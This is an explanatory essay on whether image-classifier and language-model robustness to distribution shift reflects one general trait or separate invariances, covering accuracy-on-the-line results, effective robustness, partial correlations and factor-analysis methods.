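# Is robustness to distribution shift one general trait or a set of separate invariances?

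## The two explanations and what each predicts

Robustness to distribution shift is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working on data that differ from its training data. Researchers usually study it by scoring many image classifiers on several altered test sets, such as photographs with added noise, drawings, or familiar objects in odd surroundings. Models that score well on one test set tend to score well on the others. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) scored 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found all the measures highly rank-correlated, meaning that they ranked the models in much the same order. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern among 326 classifiers. Models that kept their accuracy when the researchers swapped an object's background also tended to cope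 better with corrupted images (blur, noise, compression) and with changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes. The one clear exception among the robustness scores was robustness to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. It had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruption or to changes of style.

The correlations may arise because the models differ in some general trait that affects their scores on every altered test set. Alternatively, each kind of change may test a separate ability, and something else may produce the correlations.

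### Terms, with a running example

Suppose a team trains a classifier to name the animal in a picture. Nearly all of the team's photographs are sharp, and most of the cows stand in pasture. The classifier's accuracy on some of these photographs, held out from training, is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The team also collects three other test sets: sketches of animals, blurred photographs, and photographs of animals in unusual places, such as a cow on a beach. Accuracy on any of these is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

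A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Djolonga and colleagues write it as a difference between two probability distributions, P_train(X, Y) and P_test(X, Y), where X is the image and Y the label. In most robustness tests for image classifiers, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, sketches may be more common in the test data, but a sketch of a cow is still labeled a cow.

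Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe shifts in more detail in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They treat an image as generated from a list of attributes, one of which is the label. For the animal classifier, the attributes might be species, background, sharpness and style. A shift changes how often the attribute values occur, alone or in combination, while the process that turns attributes into images stays fixed. Under this description, the three animal test sets show different kinds of shift. "Sketch" is a style that never occurred in training, which Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift. Blur occurred in training, but rarely (low-data drift). Cows almost always appeared with grass in training, and the new photographs break that link (spurious correlation). Background is a spurious attribute here because it correlates with the label in training but does not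 determine it.

A model is invariant to an irrelevant feature if its output stays the same when that feature changes; causal theorists define invariance more strictly, in terms of interventions on the process that generates the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for invariance to a transformation T, which is simple to apply when T is blur. Each pair (x, y) of image and label is replaced with (T(x), y), and accuracy is measured again. Unchanged accuracy is only indirect evidence of invariance, since the classifier can start getting some images wrong and others right. Accuracy on sketches is even weaker evidence, because the sketches show different animals, are drawn by many people, and differ from the photographs in many ways at once.

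### The two views

The general-trait view holds that one underlying property of a model drives its robustness to many shifts. The animal classifier has more or less of this property, and the three test sets are three imperfect measurements of the amount. (In a factor model, the statistical form of the idea, one unobserved variable influences all the scores, some more strongly than others.)

The separate-invariances view holds that each shift tests its own invariance, which a model can have or lack independently of the others. For example, a classifier might ignore backgrounds but still depend on fur texture, which blur removes. On this view, any correlation between sketch and blur scores across models must come from something other than a shared robustness trait.

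Evidence for the separate-invariances view has to show that the ranking of models changes from one shift to the next, not just that some shifts reduce performance more than others. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator and changed one factor of the scene at a time. Performance fell by about 31% when the scene changed from country to town, and by about the same amount from day to night. It fell by about 10% when the other road users were swapped and about 7% in moderate rain. These differences are a good reason to report the figures separately, but one general trait could still determine which models do best on every shift, just as a single ability may decide who answers exam questions of differing difficulty.

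*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of network designs can change with the strength of a shift. It used an image generator to apply 14 shifts, including fog, snow, pencil sketch and painting, at increasing strength, and tested more than 40 classifiers. On the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low strength and worse at high strength. On the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every strength. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports similar results. Models that were more robust to a mild shift were not reliably more robust to a slightly stronger shift of the same kind, and training on strongly rotated digits did not guarantee good results on gently rotated ones.

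Both views have a problem if "robustness to painting style" already covers several abilities. Anyone who counts separate invariances has to decide how finely to divide them, and there is no natural unit. A defender of the general trait can explain a few reversals as measurement error or as specific skills on top of the general one. In practice, the dispute is over how much of the difference among models one property accounts for.

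### Three claims that look alike

Writers who speak of "general robustness" may mean any of three things, and the same correlation fits all of them.

The general-trait view requires a single property inside the model that explains its scores under different shifts. For example, an animal classifier might represent a cow by the outline of its body, which survives in a sketch, under blur and on a beach. Changing only that property would then change all three scores.

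Scores can also rise together because of a common cause in training, which doesn't show that they reflect one trait. Suppose the team switches to a much larger collection of web pictures that includes drawings, out-of-focus snapshots and animals in many settings, and all three scores go up. The classifier may still have learned three unrelated skills from three portions of the data, and if the team removed the drawings, only the sketch score might fall. Djolonga and colleagues report a real case that fits either explanation. As they increased the pretraining data and the size of the model, errors fell on all their altered test sets, and the models became less sensitive to an object's size, position and rotation. These effects could come from one property or several. The driving study is also ambiguous. Policies that received their input through large pretrained image encoders kept a success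 rate above 85% when three factors changed at once, while every policy without such features fell below 50%. The encoders may have supplied one generally useful representation, or they may equally have supplied separate tolerances of night, snow and city streets, because their pretraining images included all of these.

Finally, the test sets may overlap. Sketches usually have a blank background, so a sketch test removes the pasture as well as the photographic detail, and a classifier that relies on grass will lose points on both the sketches and the beach photographs. Blur and sketching both remove the texture of fur. In Wiles and colleagues' terms, two tests with different names can change the same attribute. Dünkel and colleagues suspect something similar in OOD-CV, a benchmark of real photographs sorted by the kind of disturbance they contain. A classifier scored lower on OOD-CV's weather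 photographs than on generated images with graded weather effects, and they attribute part of the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality, image size and noise. Scores on test sets that share side differences like these will correlate, whatever the sets are supposed to measure.

Common causes and overlapping tests are both compatible with the separate-invariances view, and without them its defenders would struggle to explain the correlations.

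### General accuracy as a rival

Scores on different shifts may correlate only because some classifiers are better than others at recognizing animals, and so get more pictures of every sort right. Suppose three classifiers have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They score 30%, 40% and 50% on sketches, and 50%, 60% and 70% on unusual backgrounds. The two sets of shifted scores correlate perfectly, but ID accuracy alone predicts both exactly, leaving nothing for a separate robustness trait to explain. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore treat ID accuracy as a confounder and credit a model with effective robustness only for OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts.

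Dividing by ID accuracy, as Hesse and colleagues do with their robustness scores, does not remove the problem. In the invented example, the sketch score is 43% of ID accuracy for the weakest classifier and 56% for the strongest, so the ratio also rises with accuracy.

The general-trait explanation is worth testing only if it posits a trait beyond ID accuracy. If the trait were just general accuracy, the explanation would reduce to the undisputed claim that good models perform well, and a robustness test would add nothing to an ordinary accuracy test.

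### Where the predictions differ

| Question | One general trait | Separate invariances | General accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores on different shifts still correlate once ID accuracy is held fixed? | Yes, across most shifts | Only where models share a cause in training or tests overlap | No |
| Does training against one shift help on another? | Yes, if the training strengthens the trait | Only if both shifts change the same attribute | Only as far as ID accuracy rises |
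| Does adding data of one kind help only on that kind? | No, the gain spreads | Yes | No, every score moves with ID accuracy |
| Do models that differ only in random seed rank the same on every shift? | Yes, if seeds vary the trait | No | Only as far as their small differences in ID accuracy decide |

Of these tests, the correlation that remains at fixed in-distribution accuracy is the easiest to compute but the least decisive, because a common cause in training would produce it just as a general trait would. Answering the two questions about training gives stronger evidence, because the experimenter changes one thing and observes the effect. Even then, a null result could mean either that the shifts are unrelated or that the training failed to strengthen the trait.

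A random seed sets things like a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Models that differ only in their seed have had the same data, so varied data cannot explain why one is better than another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also took a larger model, BiT, pretrained on about 300 million images, and ran the last stage of its training 30 times from the same starting point. In-distribution accuracy hardly varied. The ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Yet the correlations between corruptions were weak, and every 95% confidence interval included zero, so a copy that did well on one corruption was not noticeably more likely to do well on another.

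This favours separate invariances, though less than it may seem. With 50 models, the confidence interval will include zero for any observed correlation below about 0.28, and with 30 models for any below about 0.36, so a modest general trait could have gone undetected. The trait may also not vary with the random seed. If the data and architecture determine how much of it a network has, copies trained with different seeds will differ only in incidental ways.

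Differences between seeds may also be noise, so a seed that does well on one test may not do well on a second test of the same ability. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) covers a narrower kind of robustness, a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the model's output. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31.1% on Mars Frost. Chance does not explain the pixelation scores, however, because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, which would produce sampling errors of about 0.2 points against the 2.4 observed. Some of the copies were better at recognizing pixelated images, but they were not reliably better at anything else in the test.

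### What a passed test is worth

Developers check models with stress tests, which are evaluations on data that someone has deliberately changed or selected, but they can't test every change a model will meet. If robustness is a general trait, a classifier's passing on sketches and blur is some evidence that it will handle snow. If robustness is a set of separate invariances, the result is evidence only about sketches and blur. If performance on different shifts has a common cause in training, passing is evidence about the training data and carries over only to other shifts that the same data happened to cover. If general accuracy explains everything, the stress tests add no information beyond the in-distribution score.

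D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers of eye disease on retinal photographs, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The classifiers differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic that used the standard test to choose among them would have been choosing more or less at random with respect to performance on the new camera.

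Some robustness tests predict accuracy on new data better than others. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. After they adjusted for ID accuracy, a network's accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task still helped to predict its accuracy on a given one. Accuracy on artificially corrupted or adversarially altered images added little to the prediction. For the team with the animal classifier, this suggests that results on a second set of real photographs from somewhere new would predict accuracy on a third set better than results on blurred images would.

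## How far ordinary accuracy explains the correlations

To see how much general accuracy explains, researchers usually plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on one shifted test set on the vertical axis. For many shifts the points lie almost exactly on a line.

### The line and effective robustness

Researchers first saw a linear relationship between accuracy on original and shifted data when they rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks, copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, and the losses followed a regular pattern. Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a wider range of shifts. They scored 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and fitted a line to the 78 that had received ordinary training. ID accuracy predicted accuracy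 on ImageNetV2, one of the rebuilt test sets, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on frames from two video collections.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to more than 3,000 models and to satellite images, wildlife photographs and rendered objects. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, the fit explained over 99% of the variance on four other test sets with the same kinds of label. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as modern neural networks, as did networks stopped early or trained on as little as 1% of the data. Models with the same ID accuracy therefore had nearly the same accuracy on the other test sets, however they were built or trained. This is hard to reconcile with a general trait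 that varies independently of accuracy, because a nearest-neighbor classifier and a convolutional network would need to have the same amount of it whenever their accuracies matched.

Taori and colleagues turned the line into a yardstick. A model f has effective robustness

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − base(acc_ID(f)),

where base(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit the line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In full, logit(base(x)) = w·logit(x) + b, with w and b estimated from the ordinary models. Suppose w is 0.9 and b is −0.6. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy should then get 65.6% on the shifted set, and if it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 4.4 points. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should get 79.9%. If it gets 78%, its effective robustness is −1.9 points, although it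 beats the other classifier on the shifted images.

Effective robustness is not enough on its own, because a model can rise above the line by getting worse at ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a robustness method brings to the model it modifies. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection when tested on the hardest frame from a short stretch of video. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those same frames by 8.5 points on average.

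Effective robustness also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the accuracies. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, note that a straight line fitted to the raw ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracies is off by up to 4.4 points for some models. After a probit transformation, which is similar to the logit, the largest error is 1 point. The best models in Taori and colleagues' collection beat the ImageNetV2 line by about 1 to 2 points, so on the wrong scale, curvature alone could make a model look robust.

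### Why there should be a line at all

The definition of a distribution shift does not imply that the points fall on a line. Classical theory only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two distributions, which allows the points to scatter widely. Miller and colleagues give a simple theoretical model in which the points do fall on a line.

An example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d numerical features x. The features are the label times a fixed vector μ (the signal) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ computes the weighted sum θ·x and answers with its sign. For a positive example that sum has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit transformation is the inverse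 of Φ. Applying it gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now the data shift. The signal becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the noise becomes γσ. Repeating the calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and a direction chosen independently of them. When the number of dimensions d is large, two such directions are almost perpendicular, and the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With 100,000 features it is close to zero, so plotting shifted accuracy against ID accuracy on the probit scale gives nearly a straight line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, classifiers with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% get about 64%, 72% and 82% on the shifted data.

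Suppose a second shift has its own random direction. Accuracy on it also follows in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so accuracies on the two shifts correlate almost perfectly across classifiers. The tiny deviations from the lines relating each shift's accuracy to ID accuracy come from unrelated directions, so they have no systematic connection. The model contains no robustness trait or invariances, yet it produces the sort of correlation that researchers have read as evidence of general robustness.

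The result assumes that the shift Δ is independent of the classifier θ. The linear relationship can break if an adversary picks Δ after seeing θ, or if pretraining data carry information about Δ. It also breaks when the shift changes the shape of the noise rather than its size. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers. ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy on images with plain Gaussian noise, but 93% when the added noise had the same covariance as the images themselves. The theory correctly predicts this difference despite its simplicity, which counts in its favor.

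Mania and Sra start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same pictures right. For a pair of models, they define the dominance probability as the chance that the less accurate model gets a picture right and the more accurate one gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and their correct answers overlap perfectly, the 70% model gets right everything the 60% model does plus another tenth of the pictures, and the 80% model adds a further tenth. On shifted data, the middle model can depart from the line between its neighbors only if one of those tenths becomes much more common relative to the other. If the first tenth grew to 40% of the new data and the second disappeared, the models might score 50%, 90% and 90%, which would put the middle one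 20 points above the line. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, such groups changed much less, with each group's share growing by at most 38% and shrinking by at most 31%, apart from a small additive allowance. Within those limits, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line. Models with independent errors could be more than 16 points off under a shift of the same size.

On this account, the correlations come from the images as much as from the models, because the order of difficulty is roughly the same for most classifiers. Mania and Sra leave open why. If the cause is the models' shared ImageNet training data, a model trained on other data could have a different order. They suspected that this was true of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and which was the only model to show improved robustness on ImageNetV2.

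### Holding accuracy fixed

Partial correlation measures how strongly two scores go together among models with the same value of a third. For shifted test sets A and B and ID accuracy I, it is

r_AB·I = (r_AB − r_AI · r_BI) / √((1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²)).

If accuracy on sketches and accuracy on blurred photographs each correlated 0.95 with ID accuracy, ID accuracy alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 between them. If the observed correlation were 0.92, the partial correlation controlling for ID accuracy would be (0.92 − 0.9025) / (1 − 0.9025), or about 0.18. This is a weak association within the roughly one-tenth of the variance that ID accuracy doesn't explain.

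The partial correlation of 0.18 is sensitive to small changes in the raw correlation. If the raw correlation were 0.90 instead of 0.92, the partial correlation would be slightly negative, and at 0.98 it would be about 0.79. The estimate is also uncertain in small samples. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.47 with 40 models, and from about 0.04 to 0.31 with 204.

Taori and colleagues found that, among models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Several models had gained 10 points or more on corruptions but almost nothing on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Both correlations fit separate invariances better than a general trait.

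These results are weaker evidence against a general trait than they look. On ImageNetV2, almost every model sits within a point or two of the line, so there is little effective robustness to correlate with anything else. Sampling error also pulls residual correlations toward zero. One of the video test sets has only 1,109 images, which gives a model with 70% accuracy a standard error of 1.4 points, about the size of the effects in question. Noise in the ID score instead pushes the correlation up, because adjusting for an imperfect measure of general accuracy leaves some of that accuracy in both shifted scores.

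Holding accuracy fixed may also remove part of the trait being measured. Recognizing animals by their outline, for example, would probably help on ordinary photographs as well as on sketches, so subtracting whatever ID accuracy predicts would subtract part of that trait. A low partial correlation therefore shows that little is shared beyond accuracy, but not whether accuracy itself partly reflects a general trait.

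### Where the line fails

Under some shifts, OOD accuracy has no linear relationship with ID accuracy. In Camelyon17, classifiers detect tumors in breast-tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from that hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that differed in their random seed, using ten further seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the data). In nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy a little and lowered OOD accuracy. Because ID accuracy varied little, they also trained last layers together in sets of 24, penalizing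 any two that relied on the same features. This gave a wider range of models, some with higher OOD and lower ID accuracy than ordinary training had produced.

When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten epochs, the inverse pattern vanished. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues' large study also found this pattern, found a line on only some of its datasets, and reported no trade-offs. The choice of models can therefore hide an inverse relation. It could also create one, since a penalty that forces last layers apart yields classifiers that few people would train on purpose. But four of five further datasets showed inverse correlations to some degree with well-known training methods and no such penalty.

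This happens because relying on grass helps the animal classifier with ordinary cow photographs and hurts it with cows on beaches. If models differ mainly in how much they rely on grass, the best on one set will be the worst on the other. Beach scores would also be negatively correlated with scores on, say, mild blur, which leaves the grass in place. A single trait that raises every robustness score cannot easily explain that.

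Label noise can also reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found with more than 400 networks in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They built a training set of satellite images in which region and label were correlated, and applied random label noise at a rate of 0.5. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated among networks that memorized the whole training set, including the wrong labels. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker for networks that trained on noisy labels without fully memorizing them. The reversal required both the noise and the correlation between region and label.

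Their explanation concerns nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the label. To memorize a wrong label, a classifier has to find something peculiar to that example, and it ends up putting small weights on many nuisance features. Each weight is harmless on ID data, where the features do not move. But if the classifier puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 such features, and a shift moves each one by 0.5 in the unhelpful direction, the score falls by 5. Any example that the classifier got right by a smaller margin is now wrong. In simulations with a linear classifier, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because more data at the same noise rate contained more wrong labels to memorize.

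The line may be so common elsewhere because the benchmarks' shifts are too mild. For example, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows loses no accuracy if the new photographs also show most cows on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious attributes, and show that a strong positive line should not appear under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have the line. They conclude that these benchmarks do not test what their users think, and that this is why ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) so often matches or beats methods designed to remove spurious correlations.

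A clean line could also appear if every model in the collection relied on grass to the same extent, because beach photographs would then lower all their scores together. The line is informative about spurious attributes only when models differ in how much they rely on them, and Mania and Sra's figures suggest that ImageNet models are much alike.

Higher ID accuracy can go with higher OOD accuracy across a whole test set but with lower OOD accuracy on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used OOD benchmarks for groups of images with this reversed trend and found them, in some cases covering more than half of the set. Any such search will by luck find a few images that better models get wrong, so much depends on whether each group is a meaningful kind of image.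 The researchers describe their groups as semantically coherent. If that holds up, models could lack a particular invariance and still show a positive overall correlation, as long as the rest of the set outweighs the images that need it.

### Which accuracy to hold fixed

Taori and colleagues could use ImageNet accuracy as the in-distribution (ID) accuracy because most of their models were trained on ImageNet. CLIP-like models are trained on captioned web images instead, and when researchers plotted these models' accuracy under distribution shift against their ImageNet accuracy, the models were far above the trend line. Many took this as the first large gain in effective robustness.

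Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the gain depends on the choice of ID test set. They compared ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC pictures. A model does relatively badly on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the line underestimates its accuracy on the shifted set and the model appears robust.

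Their remedy is to hold both accuracies fixed:

logit(base(x, y)) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b,

where x and y are the accuracies on the two ID sets. The line becomes a plane. For models trained on LAION, another collection of web pictures with captions, average effective robustness across four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. For the YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The predictions also improved. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variance among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. An extra variable always improves a fit somewhat, but with 107 models it would not do so by anything like this much.

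The gain did not always disappear. Shi and colleagues also tested models they had not used to fit the plane. For CLIP models of a different design, trained on LAION, the average gain fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but a gain of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models whose weights blended a LAION-trained network with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet kept a gain of 4.7 points on average and 10.2 on sketches. The researchers were unsure what the training distribution of a blended model is, and drew no firm conclusion.

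How much we can conclude about general robustness from the result depends on what the second ID set contains. If LAION includes plenty of drawings, accuracy on held-out LAION pictures partly measures skill with drawings, and holding that accuracy fixed removes the skill from the comparison. The plane would then show that these models' success on sketches is ordinary accuracy on the data they learned from. This would be evidence against a special trait of CLIP-like training, but the models could still have learned several separate skills from varied data, or one broad skill that shows up on both ID sets.

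### Language models and consistency

Language models are often tested for robustness by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer stays the same. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, ran nine open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, three levels of random clutter in the prompt, and two settings of the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing words). A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

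Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and consistency rose by about 1.05 points per point of accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from competence at the task and only weakly from anything inherent in the model. At first glance, this looks like the linear relationship seen in image models, now in a new field and with newer models.

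Part of the relation is arithmetic, because a model that is right 99% of the time in every configuration can rarely give different answers. The researchers therefore compare consistency with a random baseline, the chance of 24 consistent answers if each were right independently with probability equal to the model's accuracy. On the film reviews, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, and the models' consistency was between 81% and 94%. Below 80% accuracy, the baseline is practically zero, and the models' consistency was well above that too.

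A model's results on 24 versions of one question are unlikely to be independent, since some questions are easier than others. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses afresh on the rest each time. Its accuracy is 85% and its consistency 80%. If it knew only 40, the figures would be 55% and 40%. Consistency follows accuracy closely here and far exceeds the random baseline (2% in the first case), because the model knows some answers and lacks others. Comparing consistency with that baseline therefore rules out independent successes on each version, but not this explanation.

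The 92.4% also mixes differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on the film reviews to 45% on the graduate-level questions, and about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets, as calculated from the published scores. The regression therefore mostly shows that models answer easy tests more consistently than hard ones. Comparing the robustness of models requires looking within a dataset, where accuracy predicts consistency less well. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the two gpt-oss models were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

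Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where performance and robustness correlated at 0.91 at the level of datasets. Within one of its datasets, on financial reports, the published scores for 14 models have a correlation of about −0.11, but this rises to about 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. That model answered only 4% of the questions correctly but had the highest robustness score, because ToRR measures how much a model's score varies and a model that is almost always wrong varies little. Since a model can score well on consistency by failing in the same way every time, consistency is a poor stand-in for OOD accuracy.

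The researchers acknowledge that their changes to the prompts were mild, and in their statistical tests no factor explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in accuracy on any dataset. Paraphrases and stray characters leave the question unchanged, whereas a sketch or a new hospital changes the material the model has to handle. The researchers did not test strong adversarial attacks, changes of meaning or tool use, and they left out closed models because of the cost. Their result makes it likely that a model that has mastered a task will tolerate clutter in the prompt, but gives little reason to expect the same when the task takes an unfamiliar form.

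## What a factor analysis can and cannot show

The 23 robustness measures that Djolonga and colleagues used have 253 pairwise correlations, which is too many to make sense of by reading them. Factor analysis explains such correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it to answer a similar question about whether people who do well on many different tests have one general ability or many separate ones.

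### The one-factor model

Put the scores on each benchmark on a common scale, so that across classifiers they have mean 0 and variance 1. The one-factor model is then

z_b = λ_b · F + u_b,

where z_b is a classifier's score on benchmark b, F is the amount of the factor that the classifier has, and λ_b is the benchmark's loading. The last term, u_b, is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. F also has mean 0 and variance 1. The specific parts do not correlate with F or, more importantly, with one another.

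To get the correlation between benchmarks a and b, multiply the two scores and average over classifiers. Every product that contains a specific part averages to zero, which leaves

r_ab = λ_a · λ_b.

With a single factor, loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four benchmarks produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Because four loadings determine all six correlations, r₁₂ · r₃₄ must equal r₁₄ · r₂₃ for any four benchmarks, and here both products are 0.3024. A clear failure of this equation, called the tetrad equation, rules out a single factor. But Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, points out that the equation can also hold without a single factor, because other processes lead to it.

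### Eigenvalues and variance explained

Suppose seven benchmarks all correlate at 0.6 with one another. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the seven standardized scores that varies most across classifiers, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Here the weights are equal, at 1/√7 each, and the variance is 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6. The seven scores have a total variance of 7, so the first component "explains" 4.6/7, or about 66% of it. Each of the other six eigenvalues is 0.4.

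A single factor reproduces this matrix if every loading is √0.6, or about 0.775. The factor accounts for 60% of the variance, slightly less than the first principal component, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to individual measures.

Either figure is weaker evidence for a general trait than it sounds, because one factor can explain a large share of the variance even when no such trait exists. When all the correlations are positive, the first component must have positive weights on every benchmark, as a matter of algebra. In his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causal structure behind them, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

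### How many factors to keep

An analyst can extract as many factors as there are benchmarks, so they need a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest (a scree plot) and keep the factors that come before the curve levels off. Another, the Kaiser rule, is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, the variance of a single benchmark's standardized scores.

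The Kaiser rule does not account for sampling error. Even if the benchmarks were entirely unrelated, some would correlate by chance among a limited number of classifiers. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) gives the expected range for the eigenvalues of J unrelated scores on n subjects as (1 − √(J/n))² to (1 + √(J/n))². For seven unrelated benchmarks and 50 classifiers, that range is 0.39 to 1.89, so several eigenvalues will exceed 1 by chance.

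Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed comparing the data with simulated noise instead, a method now called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many tables of unrelated random scores, each the same size as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The usual version goes through the real eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps factors until an eigenvalue fails to exceed the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. In the example, 4.6 is far above the noise and 0.4 is below it, so parallel analysis keeps one factor. A permutation null instead builds the comparison tables from the real scores, by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the classifiers separately. This destroys the links between benchmarks but keeps the distribution of scores on each.

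Both methods test only whether the benchmarks are related at all. This is an easy test for robustness scores to pass, because ID accuracy already links most of them. To test for a relationship beyond accuracy, the analyst would have to include the accuracy line in the null model, for example by shuffling only each score's deviation from that line.

Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors when the true factors correlate strongly and each has few benchmarks. Suppose one ability drives scores on four benchmarks and another drives scores on four more, with all loadings at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 between the abilities. Braeken and van Assen's formula then gives a second eigenvalue of 1.38. Unrelated scores from 50 classifiers would produce a second eigenvalue of about that size, so the analyst would probably report one general factor instead of two.

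The choice of rule also matters in current work on AI systems. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and a target of 85% of the variance. In a table of that size, unrelated scores could produce eigenvalues as high as about 3.4. Maimon and colleagues found the structure stable when they changed the tasks and models, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

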